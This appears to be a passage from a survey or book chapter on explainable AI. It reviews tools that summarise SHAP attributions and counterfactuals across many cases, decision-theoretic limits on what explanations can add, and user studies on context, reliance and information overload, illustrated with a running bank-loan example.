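Reading more explanations has limited benefit. Zhou and colleagues simulated readers who looked at 1, 10 or 30 reviews and drew conclusions in different ways. After ten reviews, only one approach produced a rule with a validity above 80%, and that rule was about stop words. Readers who started from a belief about how the model should work did badly because the belief was wrong. Those who noted a separate range for every word had over 500 rules after 30 reviews, and similar words had very different ranges.

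The researchers then spent about three hours writing nine rules that together cover every word. The rules were right 89% of the time on new reviews, but a random attribution would have fallen within their ranges about 74% of the time. Writing the rules also revealed that attributions for stop words unexpectedly tended to be positive, apparently because SHAP hides words and the classifier rates the resulting ungrammatical sentences as more negative.

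### Grouping cases by their explanations

Other researchers have built displays that show many explanations at once. The simplest approach groups cases with similar explanations. Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2020) did this in *SUBPLEX*, a tool they developed with data scientists at a retail finance company.

Sibyl, the child-welfare tool, treated two cases as similar if they had the same score, whereas SUBPLEX compares their attributions. Suppose a second applicant has a debt of 80, one late payment and four years in the job. The predicted risk is 42, as for the first applicant, but the attributions are +20, 0 and +2 instead of +10, +8 and +4. The distance between the two lists is √(10² + 8² + 2²), or about 13, so SUBPLEX may well put the applicants in different groups.

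SUBPLEX forms the groups with k-means clustering. The user chooses the number of groups, and the software starts with that many centres. It assigns each case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. With thousands of features, small random attributions can hide the real differences, so the software first applies principal component analysis, which replaces the features with a few combinations that keep as much of the variation as possible.

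The user sees a map on which each dot is a case and nearby dots have similar explanations. Beside it, bars show each feature's average attribution in each group, and small charts show how the attributions are distributed. The user can draw a line around some dots to make them a new group.

In one demonstration, an analyst exploring a credit model found a group of applicants with no large attributions and removed them as noise. This is questionable because an applicant who is average in every respect gets SHAP values of zero in the loan model without being noise. In another demonstration, the analyst added meaningless random features and retrained the model. Applicants outside the main groups had relatively large attributions for these features. He thought this was because there were so few such applicants, and reported it as a reason for caution with unusual customers. The density criterion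 also supports caution here, but the demonstration didn't check whether the model made more errors on these customers.

Chan and colleagues also interviewed five data scientists. Seeing several groups side by side helped them question the results. When a feature that should have been useless had large attributions, they wondered whether the model was overfitting or the explanation method was faulty. They were sceptical of the map, and some asked, "where are the axes in the scatterplot?" The axes have no meaning because the positions only approximate how similar the explanations are.

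#### Grouping the features too

A developer with 37 features still has 37 bars to read for each group. Chan, Nonato and colleagues (2020), in *MELODY*, group the features at the same time as the cases. They arrange the attributions in a table with a row for each case and a column for each feature or range of values, such as a debt above 50. They then scale the entries so that none is negative and all add up to 1. Their example has four cases and four features:

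$$\begin{bmatrix}0.1&0.1&0&0\\0.1&0.1&0&0\\0&0&0.2&0.2\\0&0&0&0.2\end{bmatrix}$$

The first two cases rely on the first two features, and the last two cases on the last two features. A summary that puts the cases into two groups and the features into two groups needs only four numbers, which are 0.4 for the top left block, 0.6 for the bottom right block, and 0 for the other two. Rebuilding the table from these numbers and the row and column totals shows what the summary loses. This recovers the top left block exactly, but gives 0.133 and 0.267 in the third row of the bottom right block, and 0.067 and 0.133 in the fourth. The 0.067 is an error, because the fourth case didn't use the third feature.

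MELODY looks for groups that minimise

$$T=\beta_R\,n_R+\beta_C\,n_C+D$$

where n_R and n_C are the numbers of case groups and feature groups, D measures the information lost in rebuilding the table, and the β's set the penalty for each extra group. At first, every row and every column is its own group. The software picks a group at random, tries merging it with others, and keeps the merge that lowers T most. If no merge lowers T, it leaves the group as it is. Comparing only groups that are likely to be similar cut the time for a table of credit data from 33 minutes to 5 seconds.

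If a developer uses absolute values, which the method permits, the scaling removes the important distinction between positive and negative values, so a debt of 60 (+10) and a debt of 20 (−10) look the same.

One advantage of MELODY over most of these tools is that it colours the wrong predictions in each group red. In a credit example with a neural network that was 72.6% accurate, the analyst found that the network mostly approved people with no record of missed payments, but rejected some of them for a low external credit score. The errors showed that the network missed bad risks among people with a clean record and a high score, which a loan officer could use. Chan and colleagues only planned a user study, so it isn't known whether anyone else would find such a pattern with the tool.

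### Testing a rule on a whole group

*DECE* (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020) summarises counterfactual examples instead of attributions. The user proposes a rule about the model, and the software searches for exceptions.

Suppose a developer thinks the bank's model refuses everyone with a debt of at least 45, at least two late payments and at most four years in the job. To test this rule, DECE changes one feature freely while keeping the others within the rule's limits. With two late payments and four years in the job, the risk falls to 30 at a debt of 48, low enough for a loan. Since 48 is within the rule's limits, the rule has exceptions. If the developer raises the minimum debt to 50, the nearest accepted applicants have a debt of 48, one late payment or five years in the job. All of them are outside the new rule, so DECE finds no exceptions to it.

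The display shows two histograms for each feature, one for the group and one for its counterfactual examples, with bands connecting them. Below the histograms, a line marks the values that would best separate the two predicted classes, so the user can see where to tighten the rule.

In DECE's main demonstration, a fictional medical student starts with the rule that a diabetes model predicts good health for patients under 40 with a glucose level under 100. The model makes that prediction for all 167 such patients in the data, so a simple count would confirm the rule. But DECE finds counterfactual examples within the rule's limits, so the student adds limits on body mass index, family history and number of pregnancies. The remaining exceptions have a blood pressure of 0, which is probably a missing value, so she excludes these too. The final rule covers 86 of the 768 patients.

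Günther and colleagues showed that a rule without exceptions can be informative even about a very complex model. DECE doesn't guarantee that its rule has no exceptions, because its search can miss them. The student concludes that these patients are extremely unlikely to develop diabetes, but the rule describes the model's predictions, not their health. The model was only about 76% accurate on test data, and DECE didn't check how many of the 86 became ill.

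A second demonstration, using German credit data, shows more clearly what a summary can add. A model rated all 56 men in a fairly wealthy group as good risks, and 29 of the 30 women in the matching group. Although the predictions look almost equal, the men's changed only for loans above 10,000 marks, while some of the women's changed below 6,000. The model treated the women as much closer to refusal, which neither the predictions nor a few individual explanations would have made obvious.

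Cheng and colleagues interviewed three medical students, who had 20 minutes to explore the tool. One said it would help her decide whether a patient needed treatment. The other two thought the summaries of groups would be more useful in clinical research, and worried about patients using the tool by themselves.

### When the explanations disagree

Every summary so far depends on the choices made in the explanation method behind it. *MOUNTAINEER* (Solunke, Guardieiro and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for comparing explanation methods by the overall shape of their results.

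The software sorts the cases by predicted probability and divides them into overlapping intervals. Within each interval, it groups cases with similar attributions and draws a dot for each group, then connects any two dots that share cases. If attributions change gradually as the probability rises, the result looks like a line. A loop means that cases with the same predicted probability split into two groups with different attributions, which merge again at another probability. To compare two methods, the software records where each loop or branch begins and ends, matches those from one method with those from the other as closely as it can, and takes the largest remaining mismatch as the distance.

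Solunke and colleagues applied seven attribution methods to a neural network trained on 9,871 credit applications. Five methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, gave similar lines. The other two, which measure the model's slopes, gave loops. Each loop had applicants with a recent credit inquiry on one side, for whom the time since that inquiry mattered a lot, and applicants for whom it hardly mattered on the other.

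The five methods miss the feature exactly where the model is most sensitive to it because they roughly multiply the slope by the feature's value. If the last inquiry was zero months ago, the product is zero however steep the slope is. A vote among methods is unreliable because methods can agree when they calculate nearly the same thing, as these five did. This is a problem for Solunke and colleagues' suggestion that people can have more confidence where methods agree.

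They also compared six models that predict whether New Yorkers have a job, with overall accuracy of 72% to 77%. One model's graph had a branch of young people with cognitive difficulties, so the researchers checked how all six models treated people with such difficulties. Of those who had a job, the models classified between 74% and 95% as unemployed. Most people with cognitive difficulties were unemployed, so each model was still at least 83% accurate on them, which was better than its overall accuracy. A screen that showed only accuracy on similar cases would have hidden the problem. The officer would also need to know which kind of error the model makes.

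Three explainability experts praised the tool in interviews after a guided demonstration. One of them worked mainly with SHAP and saw little use for comparing methods in everyday work.

#### Attributions beside rules

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) compares attributions with the decision rules inside a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. The software records the conditions along each path through each tree as a rule. It divides each feature's values into ranges and counts the rules for each range. The display is a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each range. The colour of a cell shows the average attribution, and the size of the square inside it shows the number of rules. Users can view SHAP and LIME grids side by side.

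On German credit data, both the attributions and the rules linked long loans and large loans to bad risk. For one feature, whether the applicant had other instalment plans, all the attribution methods showed the same direction of effect, but the rules showed the opposite. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues advise caution with such features.

The conflict may have a harmless cause. A condition near the top of a tree affects most cases, while one far down may affect only a few, yet both count as part of one rule. In a second example, on weather data, the lowest altitude of a cloud event appeared in many rules but had weak average attributions. The researchers point out that rarely used conditions increase the rule count.

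Two visualisation experts and a meteorological data expert tried the tool. All three said it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made a prediction. The meteorological expert, who knew the data best, found it hardest to relate the rules to the attributions.

### What an average hides

A pale cell in the XALIGN grid can also mean that large positive and negative attributions cancelled out. One example is the alarm that sounds when exactly one of two switches is on. If the first switch is on and the second is off, the alarm sounds, and SHAP gives each switch +0.25. If both are on, the alarm stays silent, and each switch gets −0.25. The average for "first switch on" across these two cases is zero, even though that switch always affects whether the alarm sounds.

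Averaging absolute values avoids the cancelling, and this is how the standard SHAP software ranks features for a whole model. But it can give a low rank to a feature that matters a lot to a few people. Suppose the bank's model adds 30 points of risk for a past bankruptcy, which one applicant in 100 has had. SHAP gives that applicant +29.7 and everyone else −0.3, so the average size is about 0.6. Bankruptcy would rank near the bottom, even though it decides the outcome for almost all applicants who have had one.

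*Summarize with Caution* proposes ranking features by several statistics instead of only the average. One is the range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest attribution. Bankruptcy has a range of 30, so it would move near the top. The range has the opposite weakness to the average, since a single strange case can determine it, but this also makes it useful for finding such cases.

The Microsoft-led team first interviewed ten experienced developers. All ten used average attributions in their work, even though some knew that averages hide rare but influential features. Seven of them then took part in the main study. They answered questions about a model using the usual feature ranking, then reconsidered their answers after seeing rankings by four different statistics. They became less certain that they understood the model because they noticed more of its complications. They could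 use the extra rankings to plan further checks, but worried about how long comparing them would take.

Less certainty is a good result if people were too sure to begin with, as Zhou and colleagues' simulated readers would have been. But it's also harder to act on. A developer can keep investigating a puzzling feature, while a loan officer has to accept or refuse the applicant.

### Between one case and the whole model

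A compromise is to explain each group of similar cases separately, which researchers call a cohort or regional explanation. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts a disease from age and family history. Age matters more on average. But a small change in either feature would alter the prediction for young patients with a strong family history, while no small change in either would alter it for the oldest patients.

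Meng and colleagues object to summarising a model's behaviour for a group by averaging the attributions of all its cases, because SHAP and LIME also run the model on inputs outside the group. Two models that behave identically for young patients can therefore get different explanations for those patients because the models treat old patients differently.

The CohEx method starts with random groups of cases and recomputes the attributions using only the cases in each group as reference data. It then forms new groups of nearby cases with similar attributions, and repeats both steps until the groups stop improving. In a test on hourly bicycle rentals, changing the model's behaviour outside a group altered the explanation far less with CohEx than with the other methods (an error of 0.5, compared with 2.5 to 3.6).

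This solution changes the question the explanation answers, as comparing the loan applicant only with refused applicants did. For a group of high-risk applicants, CohEx would show what makes some riskier than others, but not why the group as a whole is risky.

The groups are also unstable. Meng and colleagues ran CohEx repeatedly on the same data and compared the groups, using a score of 100% for identical groups and about 0% for agreement by chance. CohEx scored between 33% and 44% on their three data sets, while a method based on decision trees scored 100% on two of them. An officer who reran CohEx could therefore see the same applicant in a different group. The researchers list this as a problem for future work. They didn't test the explanations with people.

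Amoukou and Brunel use regions for a different reason. Suppose a bank's model uses late payments for existing customers and income for new ones. Income has no effect on the prediction for an existing customer, but SHAP can still give it a nonzero value. This happens because SHAP's calculation sometimes replaces the customer type with one from a reference case, which can turn the existing customer into a new one, for whom income matters.

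R-LOCO trains one model with all the features, then another for each feature with that feature left out. For every past case, it records how much worse the prediction becomes when each feature is missing. It groups cases with similar lists of these losses, assigns a new applicant to the nearest group, and shows that group's average losses as the explanation.

Like LossSHAP, R-LOCO uses actual outcomes, but it can also explain the prediction for a new applicant from the losses of similar past cases. One drawback is that the losses come from retrained models, so they show which features help to predict repayment, not necessarily how the bank's own model used them. Another is that cases with similar losses can have quite different features, so it may be unclear which group a new applicant belongs to.

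### Who would use these summaries

In these interviews, 14 people tried SUBPLEX, DECE, MOUNTAINEER and XALIGN. Ten were data scientists or specialists in explanation or visualisation, and the other four were the medical students and the meteorological expert. The researchers collected comments and ratings but didn't compare people's decisions with and without a summary. The results are good evidence that specialists find the tools interesting, but hardly any evidence about loan officers or doctors.

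The tools also suit how developers work. Many run inside the programming notebooks that data scientists already use, and a typical session consists of regrouping cases, checking an odd pattern and starting again. People who decide quickly, such as the child-welfare screeners who used Sibyl, have no time for such sessions.

It is more realistic for the developer to explore the groups and give the officer only the result. If MELODY shows that the model often misses bad risks among applicants with a clean record and a high credit score, the bank could check this on new data and print one sentence about it on those applicants' files.

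## What is gained by adding context to an attribution?

A bank's note on an applicant's file about risks the model misses is useful only if it improves the officer's decisions. Some researchers calculate the most that a perfect decision-maker could gain from extra information. Others add the information to an attribution and measure how people respond.

### The most that anyone could gain

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) values an explanation by how much it can improve decisions. The calculation needs the possible actions, the relevant states of the world, and a payoff for each combination of the two. For the bank, suppose a repaid loan earns $300, a default costs $700 and a refusal earns nothing. These payoffs fit the bank's 30% risk limit, because the expected profit at that risk is 0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 700 = 0.

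A decision-maker with no information about individual applicants has to treat them all alike. The average risk is 20%, so lending to everybody earns $100 per applicant. Now suppose the decision-maker also gets the model's predictions, and that they are accurate. The two-thirds of applicants whom the bank accepts have an average risk of 9%, so lending to them earns $210 each. Refusing everyone else earns nothing, which makes $140 per applicant overall. The predictions are therefore worth $40 per applicant. In general,

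$$R(V)=E_v\Bigl[\max_a E\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr],\qquad \text{value of } V=R(V)-R(\varnothing)$$

where V is the information, a is the action, s is the state of the world and u is the payoff. R(∅) is the best result without any information, which is $100 in this example.

The ideal decision-maker in this formula knows how features and outcomes are jointly distributed. For the bank, that means knowing how often applicants with any given combination of features repay. Guo and colleagues prove that such a person gains nothing from an explanation:

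$$R(X,\hat Y,Z)=R(X,\hat Y)$$

Here X is the features, Ŷ is the prediction and Z is the explanation. The software computes the explanation from the features and the prediction, so the explanation adds no information about the outcome beyond what they contain. An ideal officer would refuse the applicant with a risk of 42 with or without seeing the +10, +8 and +4. By the same reasoning, someone who sees all the model's inputs gains nothing from the prediction either.

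The theorem applies to nearest neighbours as well as to attributions, so it gives no reason to replace attributions with similar cases. Once the bank has fixed its records and its measure of similarity, the applicant's features determine which 20 borrowers are closest, how many of them defaulted, and how far the applicant is from the training data. An ideal officer already knows the true default rate for such applicants and would learn nothing from a sample of 20.

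### What people don't know

The natural reply is that no loan officer knows the default rate for every combination of ten features, and that context supplies some of this knowledge. Guo and colleagues accept that explanations can help imperfect people, and how they help depends on what the person lacks.

Attributions can help a loan officer who skims ten columns of figures and takes them in only roughly, since a few bars may be easier to use. They can also help an officer who has all the relevant knowledge but chooses badly under time pressure. This officer could compare the bars with what they know about lending to judge whether the prediction is likely to be right.

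Feature attributions can't help someone who has no idea how the features or the predictions relate to repayment, because that person has no basis for judging either the prediction or the explanation. Guo and colleagues conclude that to help such a person, an explanation would have to include information about the outcome itself, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

The local fit criterion gives an officer information they can use without any theory of lending, such as the fact that 15 of 20 similar borrowers defaulted. The density criterion is less direct, because knowing that the bank has had only two similar borrowers helps an officer only if they also know that models tend to make larger errors where data are sparse.

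So the reply succeeds in principle, but it doesn't show that the gain is large. The bank gains from seeing the neighbours' record only if it changes the decision, as it might if only two of the 20 had defaulted. If the true risk for such applicants is 10%, lending to one of them earns the bank an extra $200 on average. If one in ten refused applicants belongs to such a group, finding them all would add about $7 per applicant, averaged over all applicants, compared with $40 for the predictions. The actual gain would be smaller, because the officer would miss some of them and would sometimes lend to high-risk applicants whose neighbours happened to repay.

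Information that doesn't describe the present case can also be useful. Guo and colleagues give the example of a summary of the model's accuracy, which is the same for every case. If the summary shows that the model is often wrong, it could prompt the officer to open the payment record.

They also disagree with Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the model's recommendation. An officer who knows from past outcomes that predictions with a long bar for late payments are often wrong could use such a bar without verifying the recommendation.

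### Estimating the gain before an experiment

Researchers can use the same calculation to decide whether an experiment is worth running. Guo and colleagues used hospital records to apply it to the decision of whether to give a patient an invasive test for heart disease. Testing a sick patient scored 1, testing a healthy one scored 0, and not testing scored 0.5. A decision-maker who made ideal use of the chest X-rays and other features would raise the average score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score achievable without them.

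They also calculated how much someone could learn from an explanation alone. A nearest neighbour was more informative than LIME or SHAP values, whether the model gave it the same prediction as the patient or a different one. But the value of each explanation alone was much less than 0.12, and none added much to the radiologists' own judgments. Most of the possible gain would therefore have to come from people making better use of the X-ray itself. No radiologist saw any of these explanations, and the researchers used a fixed rule to infer the radiologists' judgments from written reports.

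Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Attribution heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with no explanation, and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8. But heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7.

The random heatmaps contained no information about whether a review was genuine, so they must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making people read more carefully or take the model's prediction more seriously. Compared with random heatmaps, the real ones added only about 3 points and the similar reviews about 1, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Without the random heatmaps for comparison, the whole improvement would have looked like an effect of the explanations. Tests of contextual information need the same safeguard, for example a group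 that sees randomly chosen past borrowers instead of similar ones.

People's own judgments of hotel reviews captured only about a fifth of the available information, which left a lot of room for improvement. In a second experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people could already tell, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. The researchers note that their calculation would have predicted this result. They recommend first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss.

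### Highlighting what people miss

People can also fail to use information they have been shown. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, before and after seeing a model's prediction. The predictions contained about 65% of the available information. People's judgments contained about 15% before they saw the predictions and only about 30% afterwards.

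The researchers' remedy is a variant of SHAP called ILIV-SHAP, where ILIV stands for "instance-level information value". It measures how much the changing prediction would improve on the person's own guess as the features are revealed. ILIV-SHAP uses SHAP's formula but replaces the expected prediction v(S) with I(S), which compares two ideal decision-makers. One has only the person's unaided guess, and the other also has the model's expected prediction given the features in S. I(S) is the difference between their average payoffs on cases with the same final prediction.

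Suppose loan officers already judge debt well but overlook time in the job. Debt would still have the longest SHAP bar, at +10, but its ILIV-SHAP value could be small, because the officers' own estimates already reflect it. Time in the job, at only +4, could get the larger value. Unlike ordinary SHAP, ILIV-SHAP requires actual outcomes and a record of what people decided without help. A bank could get both by asking officers to assess the applications for old loans.

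In a test of the method, 421 people each guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with a model's prediction. They saw six features of each house. The researchers disguised two, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with rescaled numbers, so people could hardly use them. One model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the six-feature model's data, which made the two models about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

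Some participants saw only the prediction, some also saw SHAP values, and others saw SHAP values with highlights on the features that were most valuable according to ILIV-SHAP. The table shows how much each display reduced people's average error, in percentage points.

| Display | Six-feature model | Four-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| With SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| With SHAP and highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

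Ordinary SHAP made no noticeable difference with either model. With the six-feature model, the highlights improved people's estimates by about one point more than either of the other displays, a significant difference in both cases. With the four-feature model, people who saw the highlights improved less than people who saw only SHAP. Guo, Wu and colleagues don't report a significance test for that comparison, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

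On average, the final guesses of people who saw the highlights were as far from the four-feature model's price as those of people who saw only SHAP (about 20% of the sale price in both groups). Following the model too closely therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, and the cause remains unclear. A developer who wants to use highlights should first check that the model can improve people's own judgment.

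The evidence for the benefit is also weaker than it looks. The significance tests treat each participant's 12 guesses as independent, which overstates the certainty if some people are better at using advice than others. The researchers created the missing information by disguising two features, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept. Averaged over all displays, people improved slightly more with the six-feature model, but this difference wasn't significant and came entirely from the highlights.

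ILIV-SHAP takes account of outcomes, in line with the argument for context, and it improved decisions in one condition. But the highlights don't show whether a house is unlike those in the training data or how well the model did on similar houses.

### Adding background information

In *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) compared an attribution with and without context. In a behavioural lab, 80 people without expertise in AI or insurance advised a fictional customer about the price of her car insurance. A model had set the price by multiplying the expected cost of a claim by the expected number of claims. Everyone saw a card for each feature, with its SHAP value in green if the feature lowered the price and in red if the feature raised it.

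The version with context added three kinds of text. An introduction described how the model estimates a price and how to read the cards. Each card had a general comment from an insurance expert on how its feature can affect prices. An extra card stated that the model didn't use Marianne's gender. Bove and colleagues chose expert comments instead of examples from the training data because they thought non-experts needed knowledge about insurance.

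Another version let users sort the cards, for example to put the features that Marianne could change first, and open a page with the prices she would get for other values of a feature. A fourth version had both the context and these exploration tools. Participants answered 22 questions about the explanation while using the display, then rated how satisfied they were with it on a scale from 1 to 6.

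| Version | Understanding (out of 22) | Satisfaction (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| With context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

People answered 1.15 more questions correctly with the two versions that included context than with the two that didn't. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), so the benefit is plausible but unproven. Exploration had no significant effect on understanding. Both additions significantly increased satisfaction, context by 0.72 points (p = 0.0003) and exploration by 0.42 (p = 0.03).

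Some questions were about which information the model uses, and the introduction in the context version listed it. Part of the 1.15-point gain may therefore come from people finding answers in the text, without understanding the attributions any better. Finding those answers would be useful to a customer, but it wouldn't help a loan officer recognise a wrong prediction.

The exploration tools came closer to showing how the model behaves on similar cases, because users could see the price for someone slightly different from Marianne. But these cases were artificial and had no outcomes, and some were unrealistic. For example, users could change the make and model of Marianne's car without changing its estimated value. The page carried a warning that such prices didn't accurately reflect reality.

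Bove and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment had the opposite result, with interaction improving understanding but not satisfaction. They suggest that people expect so little openness from insurers that almost any explanation pleases them. If so, the higher satisfaction might not carry over to a hospital.

### Accepting advice and deciding well

Clinicians accepted a model's recommendations more readily when they came with a clinical explanation, according to *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025). The 63 participants were surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They read descriptions of patients and made a decision before and after seeing the model's recommendation. Each clinician saw six patients with the recommendation alone, six with SHAP values added, and six with both SHAP values and a clinical explanation.

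The study measured acceptance by the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose the loan officer first puts an applicant's risk at 20%, then sees the model's estimate of 42% and settles on 31%. The officer has moved 11 of the 22 points towards the model, so the weight on the model's advice is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the officer ignored the advice and 1 if the officer adopted it completely.

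The measure is unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. An officer who goes from 41% to 44% after seeing 42% gets a weight of 3. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore excludes small gaps between the first estimate and the advice, and limits the weights to between 0 and 1. On average, participants moved 38% to 41% of the way towards an AI's advice and 44% of the way towards a human expert's. Giving large gaps more influence in the calculation raises the human expert's figure to 55%, so weights from different studies may not be comparable.

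In the transfusion study, the average weight for senior clinicians was 0.34 with the recommendation alone, 0.57 with SHAP added, and 0.73 with both SHAP and the clinical explanation. For residents, who are still in training, it was 0.51, 0.59 and 0.73. Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings rose with acceptance.

This shows that the clinical explanation was persuasive, but higher acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is good. The officer who moves from 20% to 31% has made a better estimate if the true default rate for applicants like the one in the example is 75%, and a worse one if it is 10%, yet the weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise distinguishes describing how much people rely on AI from measuring whether they rely on it appropriately, which is harder.

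A more informative measure is how often people accept correct and incorrect advice, calculated separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's. Suppose an officer at first disagrees with 20 recommendations, 12 right and eight wrong. If the officer then accepts nine of the right ones and six of the wrong ones, the acceptance rate is 75% for both. A display that produced this result would have made the officer more likely to accept advice but no better at recognising errors.

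This could be a problem in medicine, since written explanations had much the same effect on untrained people in the experiment with photographs of skin. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) recorded where physicians looked during simulations in which some of an AI's recommendations were unsafe. The physicians looked more at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones, but they didn't look noticeably more at any of the four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe. Their ratings of the explanations' usefulness also didn't match how much they looked at them.

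### Text from a language model

Writing a clinical explanation for every prediction takes an expert's time. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) automates this with software that sends SHAP values and charts to a language model and displays the text it produces. Developers can add readable feature names, descriptions of what the features measure and the purpose of the prediction. They can also choose the language and whether the text is for general readers or experts.

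The researchers tested the software on a model that detects liver disease, with five laypeople and two doctors. Participants rated their understanding of three displays from 1 to 5. The laypeople's average rose from 1.55 with SHAP charts alone to 2.64 with a generic text and 3.28 with the contextual text. The doctors' averages were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2. The doctors could already interpret the charts and wanted concise explanations more than detailed ones.

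These ratings came from seven people, and nobody tested what they had understood. Fluent text can also make an attribution seem to mean more than it does. In one example, a liver enzyme had a SHAP value of −0.03, and the text included the conclusion that the patient's level "might be in a safer range". But a negative SHAP value means only that the feature lowered the prediction, as the large breakfast did in the glucose example.

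The text also compared some of the patient's values with normal levels, which is useful context. VBridge provided this too, but calculated its ranges from the hospital's own patients. A language model's general medical knowledge doesn't show whether the patient resembles those in the training data.

The studies of car insurance, transfusions and liver disease hardly test the claim that users need to know about similar cases. None of them showed people how many similar cases the training data contained or how accurate the model had been on those cases. They also measured understanding, acceptance and ratings, not whether people made the right decision. They do suggest that background information makes attributions more pleasant to use and perhaps easier to understand.

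Experiments that showed people nearest neighbours or warned them about unusual cases bear more directly on the claim, but they didn't add this information to an attribution like SHAP. To measure what context adds, researchers would have to give all participants the same attributions, show only some participants the model's record on similar cases, and check everyone's decisions against known outcomes.

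### Can there be too much information?

In the car insurance study, people with context answered 15.90 questions correctly on average, while those with both context and exploration tools answered 15.05. This looks like information overload, where extra information makes people worse at using what they already have. Bove (2023) lists confusion from too much information among the problems of such displays in a later thesis on the same work, *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*.

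The results fit that explanation, because exploration lowered the score by 0.85 points when added to context but only by 0.05 when added to attributions alone. However, each group had only about 20 people, and scores within a group typically varied by two or three points. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.85-point drop runs from a loss of about 2.6 points to a gain of about 0.9, so adding exploration to context could lower scores substantially or even raise them slightly. A test also found no significant interaction between context and exploration. An 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 0.85 would have required about 150 people per version.

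Bove and colleagues also didn't measure mental effort, so they couldn't distinguish overload from other causes. The exploration tools may have drawn people away from the text that contained the answers, or the artificial prices may have confused them. People with both additions were the most satisfied, so any overload apparently didn't bother them.

More information can also help. In another experiment in Bove's thesis, with 112 participants, people who saw several counterfactual examples for a loan application understood the explanation better and were more satisfied than those who saw only one.

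Other studies measured effort more directly. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that the most complex and detailed explanations increased mental demand, while concise, clear displays seemed best at reducing it. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), people who saw less information generally found it easier to pick out what was important, but they didn't necessarily understand the decision better.

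The format of the added context matters as well as the amount. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 288 people judged loan applications with no AI, with an AI's advice alone, or with advice and one of several kinds of explanation. Feature-based explanations didn't make people more accurate than the other forms of AI help. Counterfactual explanations reduced mental effort, especially when the AI was right, even though people rated them as harder to understand. A designer who removed the explanations that users called confusing might therefore remove the ones that took the least effort to use.

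Information about past performance may also take more effort to use. In a study of diabetes care, *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that text explanations clearly improved people's accuracy, while charts of past performance brought only a borderline improvement. The researchers suggest that people benefited from the comparison but had to work harder to process it. A loan officer may therefore find the model's record on similar borrowers more useful as one line, such as "15 of the 20 most similar borrowers defaulted, and the model predicted eight", than as a chart.
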